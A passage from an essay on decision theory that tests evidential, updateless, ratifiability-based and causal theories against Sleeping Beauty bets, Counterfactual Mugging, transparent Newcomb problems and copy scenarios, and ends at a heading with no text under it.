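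The last two rows come from a version like the Incubator, with no Beauty on Sunday. There are two possible people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Only one of them exists after heads, with an even chance of either, and both exist after tails. If Beauty identifies herself with a particular body, she doesn't care what happens in a world that contains only Snow White. Buying is then worth ¼ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x), which is positive up to £2/3. If she regards whoever exists after heads as herself, because that person has the same psychology, her limit is £1/2. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept, and that anyone able to change their own definition of it would have a motive to do so.

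Armstrong needs more assumptions as the cases get harder. For the first three rows, which include a Sunday, he assumes only that Beauty can commit her later selves to a choice. For cases without a Sunday, he adds that the origin of a decision problem shouldn't affect the decision. For example, if Beauty woke with no memory of her life before Monday, she shouldn't have to buy those memories back before choosing. For selfish copies, he also assumes that agents should choose the same way in two situations if their choices are linked in the same way and lead to the same payoffs. A follower of CDT could object that this last assumption already assumes an evidential theory. Armstrong replies that even a follower of CDT would want other people, and her own future copies, to follow it.

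To cover agents who aren't identical copies, Armstrong defines a "self-confirming linking", a restriction on two agents' joint choices that comes true if both believe it. For example, if two duplicates in a Prisoner's Dilemma believe they will choose alike, both will stay silent, so the belief comes true. If they believed they would choose differently, both would reason from that belief to the same act, so the belief would be false. A follower of anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, then maximises expected utility given that linking, using the probabilities of an outsider who doesn't count observers.

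A linking can be true without being self-confirming. Suppose each Beauty in the first row of the table has an even chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to pay 5p more. At a price slightly above £2/3, neither will buy if she reasons alone, so they choose alike. But if both assumed that they would choose alike, a Beauty who liked the colour would buy and one who didn't would refuse, so the assumption would be false if only one of them liked it.

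Armstrong says his theory resembles EDT more than CDT but has different foundations. Unlike SIA, it works when the expected number of observers is infinite, provided utilities are bounded or there are finitely many options.

### Paying after the coin has gone against you

A critic of EDT would welcome all the verdicts so far. The drawback becomes clear when a good policy requires an act that the agent knows will only lose her money.

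In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines an honest being called Omega that can predict what you would have done in situations that never arose. Omega tosses a fair coin, it lands tails, and Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 after tails. The offer will never be repeated, and you hadn't heard of it before the toss.

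After tails, paying costs $100 and brings nothing, so you refuse under CDT. You also refuse under ordinary EDT, as LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports. You already know how the coin landed, so paying can't be good news about it. Before the flip, though, the policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 and the policy of refusing is worth nothing, so you pay under updateless EDT.

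One reader of Nesov's essay tried to make this seem natural with an example. A company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery for $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. You are away, so a friend buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Most people would probably pay him. But unlike in Nesov's case, you want to keep his friendship, and he might have given you the prize even if you weren't someone who repays.

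A symmetrical version seems to make a stronger case for paying. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid after the other result. People who always pay finish $9,900 ahead for certain, and people who never pay get nothing. But a follower of ordinary EDT can also pay if she thinks her choice after heads is evidence of what she would have done after tails. If Omega asked for $200 after tails, her willingness to pay $100 after heads would be weaker evidence that she would have paid after tails, so she would have less reason to pay.

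Another reader imagined a rival being that gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. Let p be the ex ante chance that you meet the rival rather than Omega. Then:

- the policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950
- the policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000

Paying is better only if p is below about 33%, so even the advice to pay depends on the prior. Other readers objected that once Omega is in front of you, you can hardly doubt you have met Omega. But an updateless agent doesn't use what she sees to revise p. If she thought beforehand that the two beings were equally likely, she should refuse to pay Omega for the sake of money from a being she hasn't met.

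### When both boxes are transparent

Suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and you can see $1,000 in one and $1,000,000 in the other. Taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking only the million. CDT and ordinary EDT therefore both recommend taking both, so a reliable predictor rarely puts the million in the box for people who follow either theory.

The best policy depends on what the predictor looked for. She may have asked what you would do on seeing the million, or what you would do on seeing that box empty, and filled the box if she predicted that you would leave the $1,000. If her predictions are perfect, the policies pay:

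| Policy | She considers your response to a full box | She considers your response to an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always take both | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Take one if it is full, both if it is empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both if it is full, one if it is empty | $0 | $1,001,000 |

In the usual version, the predictor considers how you would respond to seeing a full box. Updateless EDT then recommends leaving $1,000 behind, even though you can see all $1,001,000.

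The best policy in the second column is stranger. You take both boxes if you see the million, and only the empty box if you don't. With a perfect predictor, you never have to carry out the second part. But if she makes even one mistake in a million, someone with this policy will eventually find an empty box and $1,000, and leave with nothing.

A follower of ordinary EDT could get the million by binding herself in advance. Suppose that before seeing the boxes she deposits $1,001, which she'll get back only if she takes one box. Taking both would then leave her $1 worse off than taking one, so she takes one. An updateless agent takes one box even without the deposit.

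### Which prior

In these examples the ex ante view is easy to identify because it is the view from before the coin toss. Real agents have no such obvious starting point, and several have been proposed. In cohesive decision theory, which Isaacs and Levinstein attribute to Christopher Meacham, you do roughly what you would have bound yourself to do if you had been able to choose at the beginning of your life, before anyone had made predictions about you.

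The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has some sympathy for choosing policies in advance, doubts that anyone knows how to pick the prior beliefs to choose them from. You might have grown up in a religion you now reject, and you wouldn't want your childhood beliefs to govern your choices today. Giving the child an adult's understanding would help, but she would also have to know about Omega's offer without knowing how the coin landed. Possibly nobody has ever been in that position, in which case the prior would have to be the beliefs of an invented person, and someone would have to decide what that person knows.

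The choice is harder when the outcome depends on a mathematical fact instead of chance. In Carlsmith's version of the mugging, Omega uses a distant digit of π in place of a coin. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for $1,000. If it is even, Omega gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would have paid had it been odd. To someone who hasn't calculated the digit, the policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500. But the digit is in fact odd and, unlike a coin flip, could not have come out differently, so the world in which you collect the million is logically impossible.

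If the prior includes every mathematical truth, you refuse. But X in the calculator bet is also a mathematical statement, so this prior would give it a probability of 0 or 1. The calculation that gave the right limit of 99 to 1 started from ½. If the prior includes no mathematics, it isn't clear what probability it gives to 2 + 2 = 5, or how anyone could use it to calculate the value of a policy.

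One compromise is to update on proofs but not on observations. A case from the discussion of Christiano's bet raises a problem for this. Let Y1 and Y2 be independent mathematical statements, each with probability ½, and let X be the claim that both are true. Half of your copies try to prove Y1 and the other half try to prove Y2. Each attempt succeeds if the statement is true, and no copy has time to try both.

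You prove Y1, so X now has a probability of ½. Someone offers everyone who has found a proof a bet on X. If X is true, all the copies found proofs and will bet as you do. If X is false, only your half did. With $1 to win and $L to lose, and counting each half as one unit, EDT values the bet at ½ × 2 − ½ × L, so you would risk up to $2. Before anyone tried a proof, the policy of accepting was worth:

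¼ × 2 × $1 − ½ × 1 × $L

That breaks even at $1. Updating on a proof doubles the stake you will accept, much as updating on a room's colour did for Conitzer's Beauty. The stake doubles only if your choice after proving Y1 is evidence of what copies choose after proving Y2. Otherwise you would accept at most $1.

*policy selection solves most problems* proposes a middle course. A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent runs one briefly and uses its early probabilities to choose a policy for responding to the results of a longer run. She then knows enough to evaluate policies but probably not enough to know the digit. The length of the first run is still a choice, and it determines whether she pays when a quick calculation would reveal the digit. According to the essay, this method is unlikely to yield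 the insight that a real solution would.

### Whether to accept the losses

Carlsmith discusses these drawbacks using a principle that the philosopher William MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that if you are certain what you will get from each option, you should choose the one that gives you the most. Paying Omega and leaving $1,000 in a transparent box both violate it.

Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that paying can be sensible, as in Parfit's hitchhiker. You are dying in a desert, and a selfish driver who can predict your behaviour will take you to the city only if he expects you to pay him $10,000 once you arrive, though he can't make you pay. If you follow CDT or ordinary EDT, you would keep the money, so the driver leaves you in the desert. Carlsmith says that in the desert he would accept an elaborate and costly device that punished him for not paying. If the device would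 be worth having, being able to keep a commitment without it seems even better.

He also thinks the dispute is partly about words. Both sides agree that it is better to be someone who pays, and that anyone who can bind herself to pay should do so. They disagree about whether to call the payment rational or an irrational act that follows from a disposition worth having. This seems right about the desert, but in the city someone who never bound herself still faces the practical question of whether to hand over $10,000.

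Carlsmith also argues that one-boxers have already gone some way towards rejecting Guaranteed Payoffs. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, a friend who could see into the opaque box would tell them, whatever she saw, that taking both boxes gets them more. One-boxers know this before asking and take one box anyway. A follower of ordinary EDT can reply that her choice is evidence about the box only while she doesn't know what is in it. But that is why she would pay not to look. An updateless agent has no reason to pay, because it would still take one box after looking.

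XOR Blackmail also favours updateless choice. Suppose the disaster is a termite infestation that has a 1% chance of happening and would cost $1,000,000, and the letter asks for $1,000. People who would pay receive the letter whenever they don't have termites, so their policy costs 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990 on average. People who would refuse receive it only when they do have termites, so their policy costs 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 on average. Choosing policies in advance therefore fixes the case that Carlsmith considers most damaging to ordinary EDT.

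The case against starts from how much an agent might have to give up. In another of Carlsmith's examples, you have a button that will destroy the world. Aliens want to enslave humanity and need the world intact, so they'll invade only if they predict that you won't press it. You would rather be enslaved than dead, but a policy of pressing would have kept them away. They predicted that you wouldn't press, and they have arrived. Carrying out the policy now would kill everyone to deter an invasion that has already begun. (*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* would add that the ex ante view has no authority over someone who knows more.)

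Carlsmith doesn't regard such losses as decisive. He worries more that nobody can say what the theory recommends. A ban on knowingly choosing a smaller payoff would at least rule out some foolish acts. Someone who drops that ban, and who also uses an invented person's beliefs to reason about situations she isn't in, has little way of telling when she has made a mistake.

Christiano sees the question as partly about what you care about. Suppose you are split into copies A and B, each with a button. If A presses hers, she loses $1 and B gains $2. B's button does nothing. Before learning which copy they are, both would press, since each is as likely to gain $2 as to lose $1. Once A learns that she is A, she presses only if she cares about B. Before learning this, both copies would expect to benefit from agreeing to care about each other, which gives them a reason to become updateless. Christiano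 agrees that it feels odd to give up a real dollar for B if she doesn't exist. He suspects it feels odd because we use "exist" in a confused way, but he doesn't offer a clearer meaning.

### Whether it is still evidential

By the usual definition, someone who pays Omega isn't following EDT. She would be sorry to learn that she had paid, because she knows she will get nothing in return. The policy of paying had the higher news value only for someone who didn't know how the coin had landed. Isaacs and Levinstein say that their target is classic EDT, so a defender who adopts this repair has in effect conceded their point about Torture.

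Christiano would call the result EDT properly understood. He sees a good argument for ranking options by conditional expected utility, but none for updating the probabilities first. The usual arguments for updating concern how people should bet, and his agent already bets at the right odds without updating.

The theory also still judges a policy by how good the news of adopting it would be. In the copying cases this makes no difference, because a plan that Beauty adopts on Sunday causes what she does at both awakenings. A follower of CDT who chose whole plans on Sunday would choose the same ones. She would also one-box in Newcomb's problem if she adopted her plan before the predictor studied her. Isaacs and Levinstein make this point about cohesive decision theory, which recommends one-boxing because it fits the earlier plan rather than because it is good news.

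The two versions come apart when a policy is a sign of something it can't cause. Suppose that the predictor made her forecast from your genes before you were born. No plan of yours could have influenced her, so the causal version takes both boxes and the evidential version takes one. Or suppose that your partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a duplicate. If someone copied you after you adopted a policy of silence, your duplicate inherited it, and both versions stay silent. If you and the duplicate have been separate for years and still think alike, only the evidential version does. (Functional decision theory also recommends silence.)

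But a policy can also be a sign of something bad that it doesn't cause, and choosing a policy may then amount to news management again. In one example, a factory makes equal numbers of two kinds of robot, smoke-lovers and others. Smoking is worth 10 to smoke-lovers and −1 to the others, and destruction is worth −100 to both. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, whether it smokes or not. Each robot's preferences determine its choices, but it can learn its preferences only from what it does. Both kinds also smoke by accident 1% of the time.

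Smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover, so a smoke-lover following EDT will smoke as long as doing so raises its probability of destruction by less than ten percentage points. If smoke-lovers smoked freely, smoking would be much stronger evidence of destruction than that, so they must mostly abstain. In equilibrium, they smoke about 1.5% of the time, missing nearly all of the pleasure, and the hunter destroys them anyway. Under CDT they would smoke. Choosing a policy in advance doesn't help, because the problem comes from the robots' ignorance, and choosing with even less knowledge wouldn't remove it.

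The example depends on a peculiar kind of robot, and different payoffs reverse the result. Suppose the robots don't mind destruction, but smoking makes any survivor very ill. To a smoke-lover, smoking is worth 10 if the hunter will destroy it and −90 otherwise. The other kind never wants to smoke, so, accidents aside, a robot that smokes must be a smoke-lover, which the hunter will destroy. Smoking is therefore worth 10 under EDT. Under CDT, the calculation uses the even odds that the robot started with, so smoking is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 90 = −40. A smoke-lover that follows CDT therefore abstains, although smoking wouldn't have harmed it.

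## Adding a test that acts must pass

Updateless EDT stops John from paying in the cell, but it also makes people hand over money after a coin toss has gone against them. Other repairs leave John's beliefs as they are, so he still thinks torture is 90% likely if he refuses to pay and 86.7% likely if he pays, but they allow EDT to recommend an act only if it passes a further test. Philosophers designed these tests for older problems, such as Newcomb's problem and the Smoking Lesion, so it isn't obvious what they imply about copies.

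### Standing by a decision

Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* gave EDT its standard form, added a test in the second edition in 1983. He distinguished deciding on an act from performing it, since something may go wrong in between. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best on the supposition that you have decided on it. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, puts this precisely. Write a* for the decision to do a, and V for news value. Then:

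a is ratifiable if V(a | a*) ≥ V(b | a*) for every alternative b

Suppose you are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner who thinks as you do. If you have decided to confess, your partner has almost certainly decided the same, and will confess even if you stay silent at the last moment. Confessing then gets you 5 years and silence gets you 8, so confessing passes. If you have decided to stay silent, your partner will almost certainly stay silent too. You would then serve 1 year for silence and none for confessing, so silence fails. Jeffrey welcomed this result because he thought staying silent was a mistake.

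For John, everything depends on what a slip in one round tells him about the other round:

| Slips in the two rounds | John has decided to | Torture, if he then pays | Torture, if he then refuses | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | pay | 86.7% | 86.7% | refuse |
| Unrelated | refuse | 90% | 90% | refuse |
| Always the same | pay | 86.7% | 90% | pay |
| Always the same | refuse | 86.7% | 90% | pay |

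If his slips are unrelated, he already gets all the good news from deciding to pay, and actually paying adds only the cost, so paying fails the test and refusing passes.

The test also stops the lottery player from paying for the machine that copies her if she has won. If she uses SIA and has decided to pay, she is probably one of the winner's billion copies, whose switches do nothing. Her chance of having won is 0.999 whether or not she then presses the switch, so pressing it would cost her £100 and gain her nothing.

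But the test doesn't stop her from promising to create people if she has lost. Nobody else is making a decision in that case. Under SSA with a wide reference class, her good news comes from the people the machine would create, so it depends on whether she actually sets the machine up. If she decides to set it up but forgets, nobody else will ever exist, and her chance of having won is one in a million. If she does set it up, her chance is 0.999. The news value is £998,900 if she sets it up and £1 if she doesn't, so setting it up passes the test and not setting it up fails.

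### Copies that slip together

The last two rows of the table adapt an objection by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Suppose whatever would stop you from carrying out your decision would also stop your partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If you have decided to confess but then stay silent, your partner will stay silent too, and you will serve 1 year instead of 5. Confessing now fails the test and staying silent passes. Jeffrey reported the objection in his second edition and admitted that his rule didn't solve every problem case.

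Sobel finds van Fraassen's version hard to believe. A change of mind doesn't count as a slip, because the test supposes that the decision is final. A slip would therefore have to be an accident, such as a stroke, and there is no reason to expect both prisoners to have one at the same moment.

This reply is less convincing when the agents are copies. Yudkowsky's lottery player is a computer program, and a fault that makes one copy press the wrong switch could make all of them press it. If her slips always match her copies' slips, paying for the copying machine passes the test. John's slips may be linked too, because he has the same hands and nervous system in both rounds. Even a very weak link between them is enough to make him pay, as it was with his choices.

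Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives a definition that does not mention slips. You suppose that you do a, work out how likely each upstream factor K then is, and keep those probabilities while you compare a with the alternatives:

U(b | a) = Σ Pr(K | a) · u(K, b)

a is ratifiable if U(a | a) ≥ U(b | a) for every alternative b

This version blocks all three purchases. For example, if the player sets up the machine to create people, she has a 0.999 chance of having won. Given that chance, setting it up is worth about £998,900 and not setting it up is worth about £999,000, so setting it up fails the test.

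Skyrms's version needs a list of the factors the act can't influence. Jeffrey had hoped to do without causal notions, and avoiding them is one of EDT's main attractions. As Skyrms points out, anyone who has the list can find the right act more simply with CDT.

### What else the test forbids

Suppose a Newcomb predictor forecasts decisions rather than acts, and you are 95% confident of the million if you one-box and 5% confident of it if you two-box. If you have decided to one-box, taking one box is worth £950,000 and taking both is worth £951,000. If you have decided to two-box, the figures are £50,000 and £51,000. Taking both is worth £1,000 more in each case, so only two-boxing passes the test. Under Skyrms's definition, the same is true if she forecasts acts.

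EDT and CDT still disagree in some cases after this test is added. In an example that Skyrms calls the Nice Demon, you choose between two acts, and a demon has already arranged a reward for the act it predicted. If the demon predicted correctly, you get 1 for the first act or 2 for the second. Otherwise you get nothing. You are certain that the demon is right and 90% confident that it predicted the first act. Both acts are ratifiable, since you'd be glad of whichever one you chose. EDT recommends the second act, which has an evidential expected value of 2, compared with 1 for the first. CDT recommends the first, which has a causal expected value of 0.9, compared with 0.2 for the second.

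Sobel's main objection is that the test can also approve an act that he considers plainly foolish. In his example, you are in a cinema and would love some popcorn, but you are nearly sure that it has sold out. You also believe that the screen flashes an invisible advertisement exactly when there is popcorn, and that you'll go to the lobby only if the advertisement influences you. Going is therefore strong evidence of popcorn. Sobel argues that going passes Jeffrey's test and staying fails, although staying is the sensible choice. His objection will persuade only people who already accept CDT. Nearly everyone in this position who goes to the lobby finds popcorn, so a one-boxer would advise going. Nobody can defend paying in John's case in the same way, because payers face torture as often as non-payers.

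In some problems, no act passes the test. Skyrms's Mean Demon predicts which of two acts you will choose and punishes you if you do what it predicted, by 50 for the first act and by 100 for the second. Once you settle on either act, you should expect the demon to have predicted it, so the other act looks better. Death in Damascus, which *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* retells, has the same form. Death has predicted which city you'll be in tomorrow and will be waiting there, so whichever city you choose, you'll wish you had chosen the other.

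Isaacs and Levinstein distrust ratifiability requirements for this reason. Plain EDT recommends the Mean Demon's first act, since losing 50 is better than losing 100, but the test rules that act out without recommending another. *Back to ratificationism?* similarly objects that the rules produced by adding the test to CDT often make no recommendation in the cases they were meant to settle.

If a defender goes back to plain EDT whenever no act passes, John's kidnappers can again easily get him to pay. Suppose they promise him $2 for paying, but only if they predicted that he would refuse, and he knows they predict well. If he has decided to refuse, he can expect to gain $1 by paying. If he has decided to pay, he can expect no reward, so he'd save $1 by refusing. Neither act is ratifiable, so he goes back to plain EDT and pays because paying would be good news.

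### Noticing the motive first

Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that EDT doesn't need an extra rule, because agents who know themselves well enough never get misleading evidence from their own acts. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives a version of the Smoking Lesion in which cancer is worth −10 to you and smoking +1. Cancer is 80% likely if you smoke and 20% likely if you don't. Smoking is worth 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and abstaining is worth 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so under EDT you should abstain.

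But the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to. If you notice a craving, you already have the evidence of the lesion that smoking would give you. Suppose that, given the craving, cancer is 80% likely whether or not you smoke. Smoking is still worth −7, but abstaining is now worth −8, so EDT recommends smoking. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, after the "tickle" of desire.

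The general claim is that once you know your own beliefs and desires, R, your act A tells you nothing more about an upstream factor K:

Pr(K | A, R) = Pr(K | not A, R)

Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out what this requires. A rational agent's choices must depend only on her beliefs, desires and deliberation, and she must know this and be sufficiently aware of all three. If she sometimes fails to carry out her choices, those failures must not be biased towards the act that fits the state of the world.

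Eells applied the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor bases her forecast on your beliefs and desires, and you know what they are, your choice gives you no further evidence about what is in the box, so EDT recommends two-boxing. Unlike most defenders of EDT, Eells didn't want it to recommend one-boxing.

Isaacs and Levinstein say this can't help John. A craving for cigarettes is a sign of the lesion whether or not you smoke, but a red light is fake only if John actually paid in round 1, so his fear of torture alone doesn't make it fake. He may know exactly how much he fears torture and still not know whether that fear will lead him to pay. Until he knows, paying now is evidence that he paid before.

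Suppose instead that he can work out from his motives that he will refuse. He then gives paying a probability of zero, and EDT can't assign a news value to such an act. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) makes this point about XOR Blackmail, where a follower of EDT pays the blackmailer even if she knows herself perfectly. She would refuse only if she became certain that she wouldn't pay. If someone else has to find the right act and then convince her that she will do it, EDT hasn't guided her choice.

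(The same work claims that ratifiability doesn't help her either. This is true under Jeffrey's definition, because the blackmailer predicts what she will do, slips included. Under Skyrms's definition paying fails, since on the supposition that she pays there is no disaster, and she would do better to keep her money.)

In a later version of the defence, the agent notices which way she is leaning and recalculates until her inclination settles. If John notices that he is leaning towards paying, he can infer that he leaned the same way in the other round. His confidence in torture has then already fallen to 86.7%, and he has no further reason to pay. This would work if the match between rounds covered only his inclinations. But John is certain that his final decisions match, so a last-minute change of mind would be evidence that he changed his mind in the other round too.

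Armendt uses van Fraassen's prisoners against Eells in a similar way, because knowing your motives gives you no information about slips they don't cause. Eells and the philosopher Elliott Sober had replied that someone whose acts are forced into line with the facts by an outside influence isn't in a position to make a rational choice. They thought this was a matter of degree, and that EDT fails only to the extent that the agent isn't in such a position. Armendt answers that rational choice has a point whenever the outcome isn't inevitable. John's case doesn't depend on that answer, because no outside influence forces him to do anything.

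Knowing her motives doesn't help the lottery player either, because her good news comes from how many people each machine would create, whatever her reasons for using it.

The tickle defence also allows one-boxing in some cases. If the predictor makes her forecast by running a copy of you, your choice is still evidence of the copy's choice even when you know all your motives, so EDT recommends one box. But this doesn't help a defender with John, since EDT recommends one box here only because the defence doesn't work on copies.

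### Treating the coin as settled

Daniel Dohrn proposed a third test in *Egan and Agents*. It applies to any feature F of the world that meets three conditions:

- Your acts don't influence F.
- Your confidence in F differs depending on which act you suppose you will do.
- You care whether F is true.

Dohrn asks you to suppose first that F is true and then that it's false. Either way, F is the same whichever act you choose, but EDT lets the probability of F vary with the act. You therefore know in advance that EDT's comparison of the acts will mislead you. In such cases, Dohrn says you should decide using "fictive" probabilities, which give F the same chance under every act. By default, that chance is the average of F's original probabilities under the different acts.

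In his example, Coco loves chocolate and gets migraines. A condition that precedes migraines makes people eat chocolate, but chocolate doesn't cause migraines. Coco thinks there is a 0.9 probability that he has the condition if he eats chocolate and a 0.2 probability if he doesn't. With −100 for a migraine and +1 for chocolate, the expected value under EDT is −89 for eating it and −20 for abstaining. Using the average of the two probabilities, 0.55, for both acts gives −54 for eating it and −55 for abstaining, so he eats it.

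For John, F is the coin having landed tails. He now uses the average of 86.7% and 90%, about 88.4%, for both acts, so paying is worse by exactly $1. For the lottery player, F is the ticket having won, and the test rules out both of her purchases in the same way. The result is the same whether the good news comes from copies, slips or people who don't yet exist.

The test can also treat what a copy does as the settled feature. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* describes a bet in which Beauty chooses Left or Right each time she wakes. Left pays $5 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays $2 at each awakening if it landed tails. On Sunday, always choosing Left is worth $2.50 and always choosing Right is worth $2. But a thirder who follows EDT counts the second awakening twice and chooses Right:

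- Left: ⅓ × $5 ≈ $1.67
- Right: ⅔ × 2 × $2 ≈ $2.67

Her choice doesn't influence what she does at the other awakening, so Dohrn's test applies. Using the average, she gives that awakening an even chance of Right whatever she does now. This adds ⅔ × ½ × $2, or about $0.67, to both acts:

- Left: $1.67 + $0.67 ≈ $2.33
- Right: ⅔ × $2 + $0.67 = $2.00

With this test, she chooses Left. She also refuses Briggs's waking bet and Conitzer's bet in the white and black rooms, because she evaluates each bet as a thirder who follows CDT would.

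But she will also confess in a Prisoner's Dilemma with an exact duplicate. If she gives her duplicate an even chance of confessing, whatever she does herself, she can expect an average of 2.5 years in prison if she confesses and 4.5 if she stays silent. In Newcomb's problem, the averaged chance of the million is a half, so taking one box is worth £500,000 and taking both is worth £501,000. Dohrn accepts this and recommends two-boxing.

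The averages cause trouble when there are more than two options. Suppose the lottery player can pay for the copying machine, keep her ticket without paying, or sell it for £10,000. Her chance of having won is 0.999 if she pays and one in a million if she takes either other option. The average of these three chances is about a third, so she values an uncopied ticket at £333,000 and turns down £10,000 for it, even though it was worth £1 before the draw.

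Dohrn allows her to use a different figure as long as it is the same for every act, and one in a million would avoid the mistake. But he has a reason not to always use ordinary low probabilities. In a case by the philosopher Andy Egan, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He is fairly sure that he isn't one and that only a psychopath would press it. If he keeps his low probability of being a psychopath, he will press the button, and Dohrn thinks he clearly shouldn't. Dohrn suggests that Paul's fear of a terrible outcome may justify a higher figure, but doesn't give a precise rule for choosing one.

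### Whether one-boxing can survive

How much one gives up by adding these tests depends on what one wants from EDT. According to *Tournament Decision Theory*, most decision theorists have come to favour two-boxing, so they lose nothing if a test makes EDT recommend it. But CDT already recommends two-boxing, and it also recommends that John keep his dollar. Noonan argues that two-boxing is irrational and that any theory that recommends it is unacceptable. Someone who follows EDT for this reason needs a test that stops John from paying but still allows one-boxing.

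Jeffrey's test can endorse one-boxing and reject John's payment if the slips are of the right kind. Suppose Newcomb's predictor foresees what you will do, including any slip. If you decide to one-box but take both boxes by accident, you should expect the black box to be empty, so one-boxing passes. If John's slips in the two rounds are unrelated, his payment fails. But if the predictor forecasts only decisions and John's slips always match, EDT with this test recommends taking both boxes and paying the kidnappers. John's payment is foolish because it doesn't affect the coin, no matter how often his hand slips.

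A more promising change is to hold fewer things fixed. At one point Dohrn describes F as independent of your decision procedure as well as your choice. If the test applied only to features that meet this stricter condition, it would still cover John's coin and the lottery draw, since neither depends on how anyone makes decisions. But it wouldn't cover the forecast of a predictor who has studied how you decide, or the choice of a duplicate who decides as you do. So you would keep your dollar, take one box and stay silent with your duplicate.

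Functional decision theory gives the same verdicts, and it makes the same distinction as the revised test between what depends on an agent's decision procedure and what doesn't. A follower of EDT who uses this test has to say when a duplicate's choice or a forecast depends on her procedure, which is the hardest thing to explain in functional decision theory too.

The revised test also fails to prevent the betting losses. Beauty no longer holds fixed what she does at her other awakening, because that depends on her decision procedure. If she is a thirder, she goes back to choosing Right and accepting Briggs's and Conitzer's losing bets. As long as she updates in the ordinary way, she can avoid these losses only by ignoring what her choice shows about her other awakening, but then she has no reason to stay silent with a duplicate.

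## Whether causal decision theory does better with copies

CDT already ignores what Beauty's choice shows about her other awakening, so a thirder who follows it counts that awakening only once, through her probability for tails. She values Briggs's waking bet at ⅓ × (−$19.90) + ⅔ × $5.10 ≈ −$3.23 and refuses it. Beauty wakes 1.5 times per run on average, and 1.5 × −$3.23 ≈ −$4.85, which is also the expected value of always accepting when calculated on Sunday, before the coin toss.

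A halfer who follows CDT has no such protection. With a sweetener of 10 cents, Hitchcock's bets pay:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | −$14.80 | +$15.10 |
| Waking bet, each time | +$10.10 | −$9.90 |
| Total if she accepts every bet | −$4.70 | −$4.70 |

The Sunday bet is worth $0.15, so she takes it. On waking, the halfer values the second bet at ½ × $10.10 − ½ × $9.90 = $0.10 and takes it too. A thirder values it at ⅓ × $10.10 − ⅔ × $9.90 ≈ −$3.23 and refuses it.

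The halfer accepts even if she is certain that she will accept at her other awakening. In Briggs's calculation, which Zhang reproduces, the expected loss from accepting there lowers the value of both options equally. Accepting is worth −$4.85 and refusing −$4.95, so accepting is still 10 cents better.

*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* argues that a halfer isn't irrational just because a bookmaker can exploit her. She might compare herself to a two-boxer, who also ends up poorer than she could have been. But the two-boxer can say that the predictor never gave her a chance at the million. The halfer doesn't have that excuse, because Hitchcock's bookmaker offers everyone the same bets, and a thirder who follows CDT comes out 15 cents ahead on average.

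### Games whose payoffs add up

The thirder's success isn't peculiar to these bets. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer proves that it extends to all additive games. A game is additive if:

- Beauty's choices don't affect how often she wakes or what she knows when she does
- what each choice adds to her total doesn't depend on what she chooses at her other awakenings

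In such a game, a thirder who follows CDT maximises her expected total payout as judged ex ante. To see why, take all the awakenings that Beauty can't tell apart, and suppose that she does a at each of them. Write r(v) for the way the coin lands in the world that contains awakening v, and π(v, a) for what a adds to her total there. Together, these awakenings contribute the following to the ex ante value of her policy:

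Σ Pr(r(v)) · π(v, a)

A thirder who wakes gives each of these awakenings a probability proportional to Pr(r(v)). Under CDT, she should therefore maximise the same sum, divided by a number that is the same for every act. A halfer divides Pr(r(v)) by the number of indistinguishable awakenings in that world, so she gives too little weight to worlds where she wakes often.

For example, suppose Left pays $3 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays $2 at each awakening if it landed tails. A halfer who follows CDT values Left at $1.50 and Right at $1, so she presses Left. A thirder who follows CDT values Left at $1 and Right at $1.33, so she presses Right. Calculated on Sunday, the expected value of always pressing Right is $2, compared with $1.50 for always pressing Left.

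Conitzer's result for CDT still holds when Beauty's awakenings differ in some irrelevant detail, unlike the optimality result for EDT with the minimal rule. In another of his examples, a three-sided coin lands heads, tails or on its edge with equal probability. Beauty wakes once in a red room if it lands heads, once in a blue room if it lands tails, and once in each if it lands on its edge. Choosing Left pays $3 if the coin landed heads or tails, and choosing Right pays $2 at each awakening if it landed on its edge.

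In the red room, a thirder gives heads and edge a probability of 1/2 each. Under CDT, she values Left at $1.50 and Right at $1, so she presses Left. Under EDT, pressing Right here is strong evidence that she also presses Right in the blue room, so she values Right at up to ½ × $4 = $2 and presses it. But ex ante, always pressing Left is worth ⅔ × $3 = $2, while always pressing Right is worth only ⅓ × $4 ≈ $1.33.

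The theorem also implies that a thirder who follows CDT is safe from Dutch books if she knows in advance which bets she will be offered, her bets don't affect each other or her awakenings, and she gets the same offer at awakenings she can't tell apart. She could refuse every bet and lose nothing, so a strategy that maximises her expected total can't lead to a sure loss.

Conitzer doesn't think this settles how Beauty should form beliefs. A halfer can reply that Beauty need not choose as she would have wanted on Sunday, the same reply used to defend updating EDT against Briggs's bets. If that reply fails for EDT, it also fails for the halfer who follows CDT.

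### When the awakenings have to coordinate

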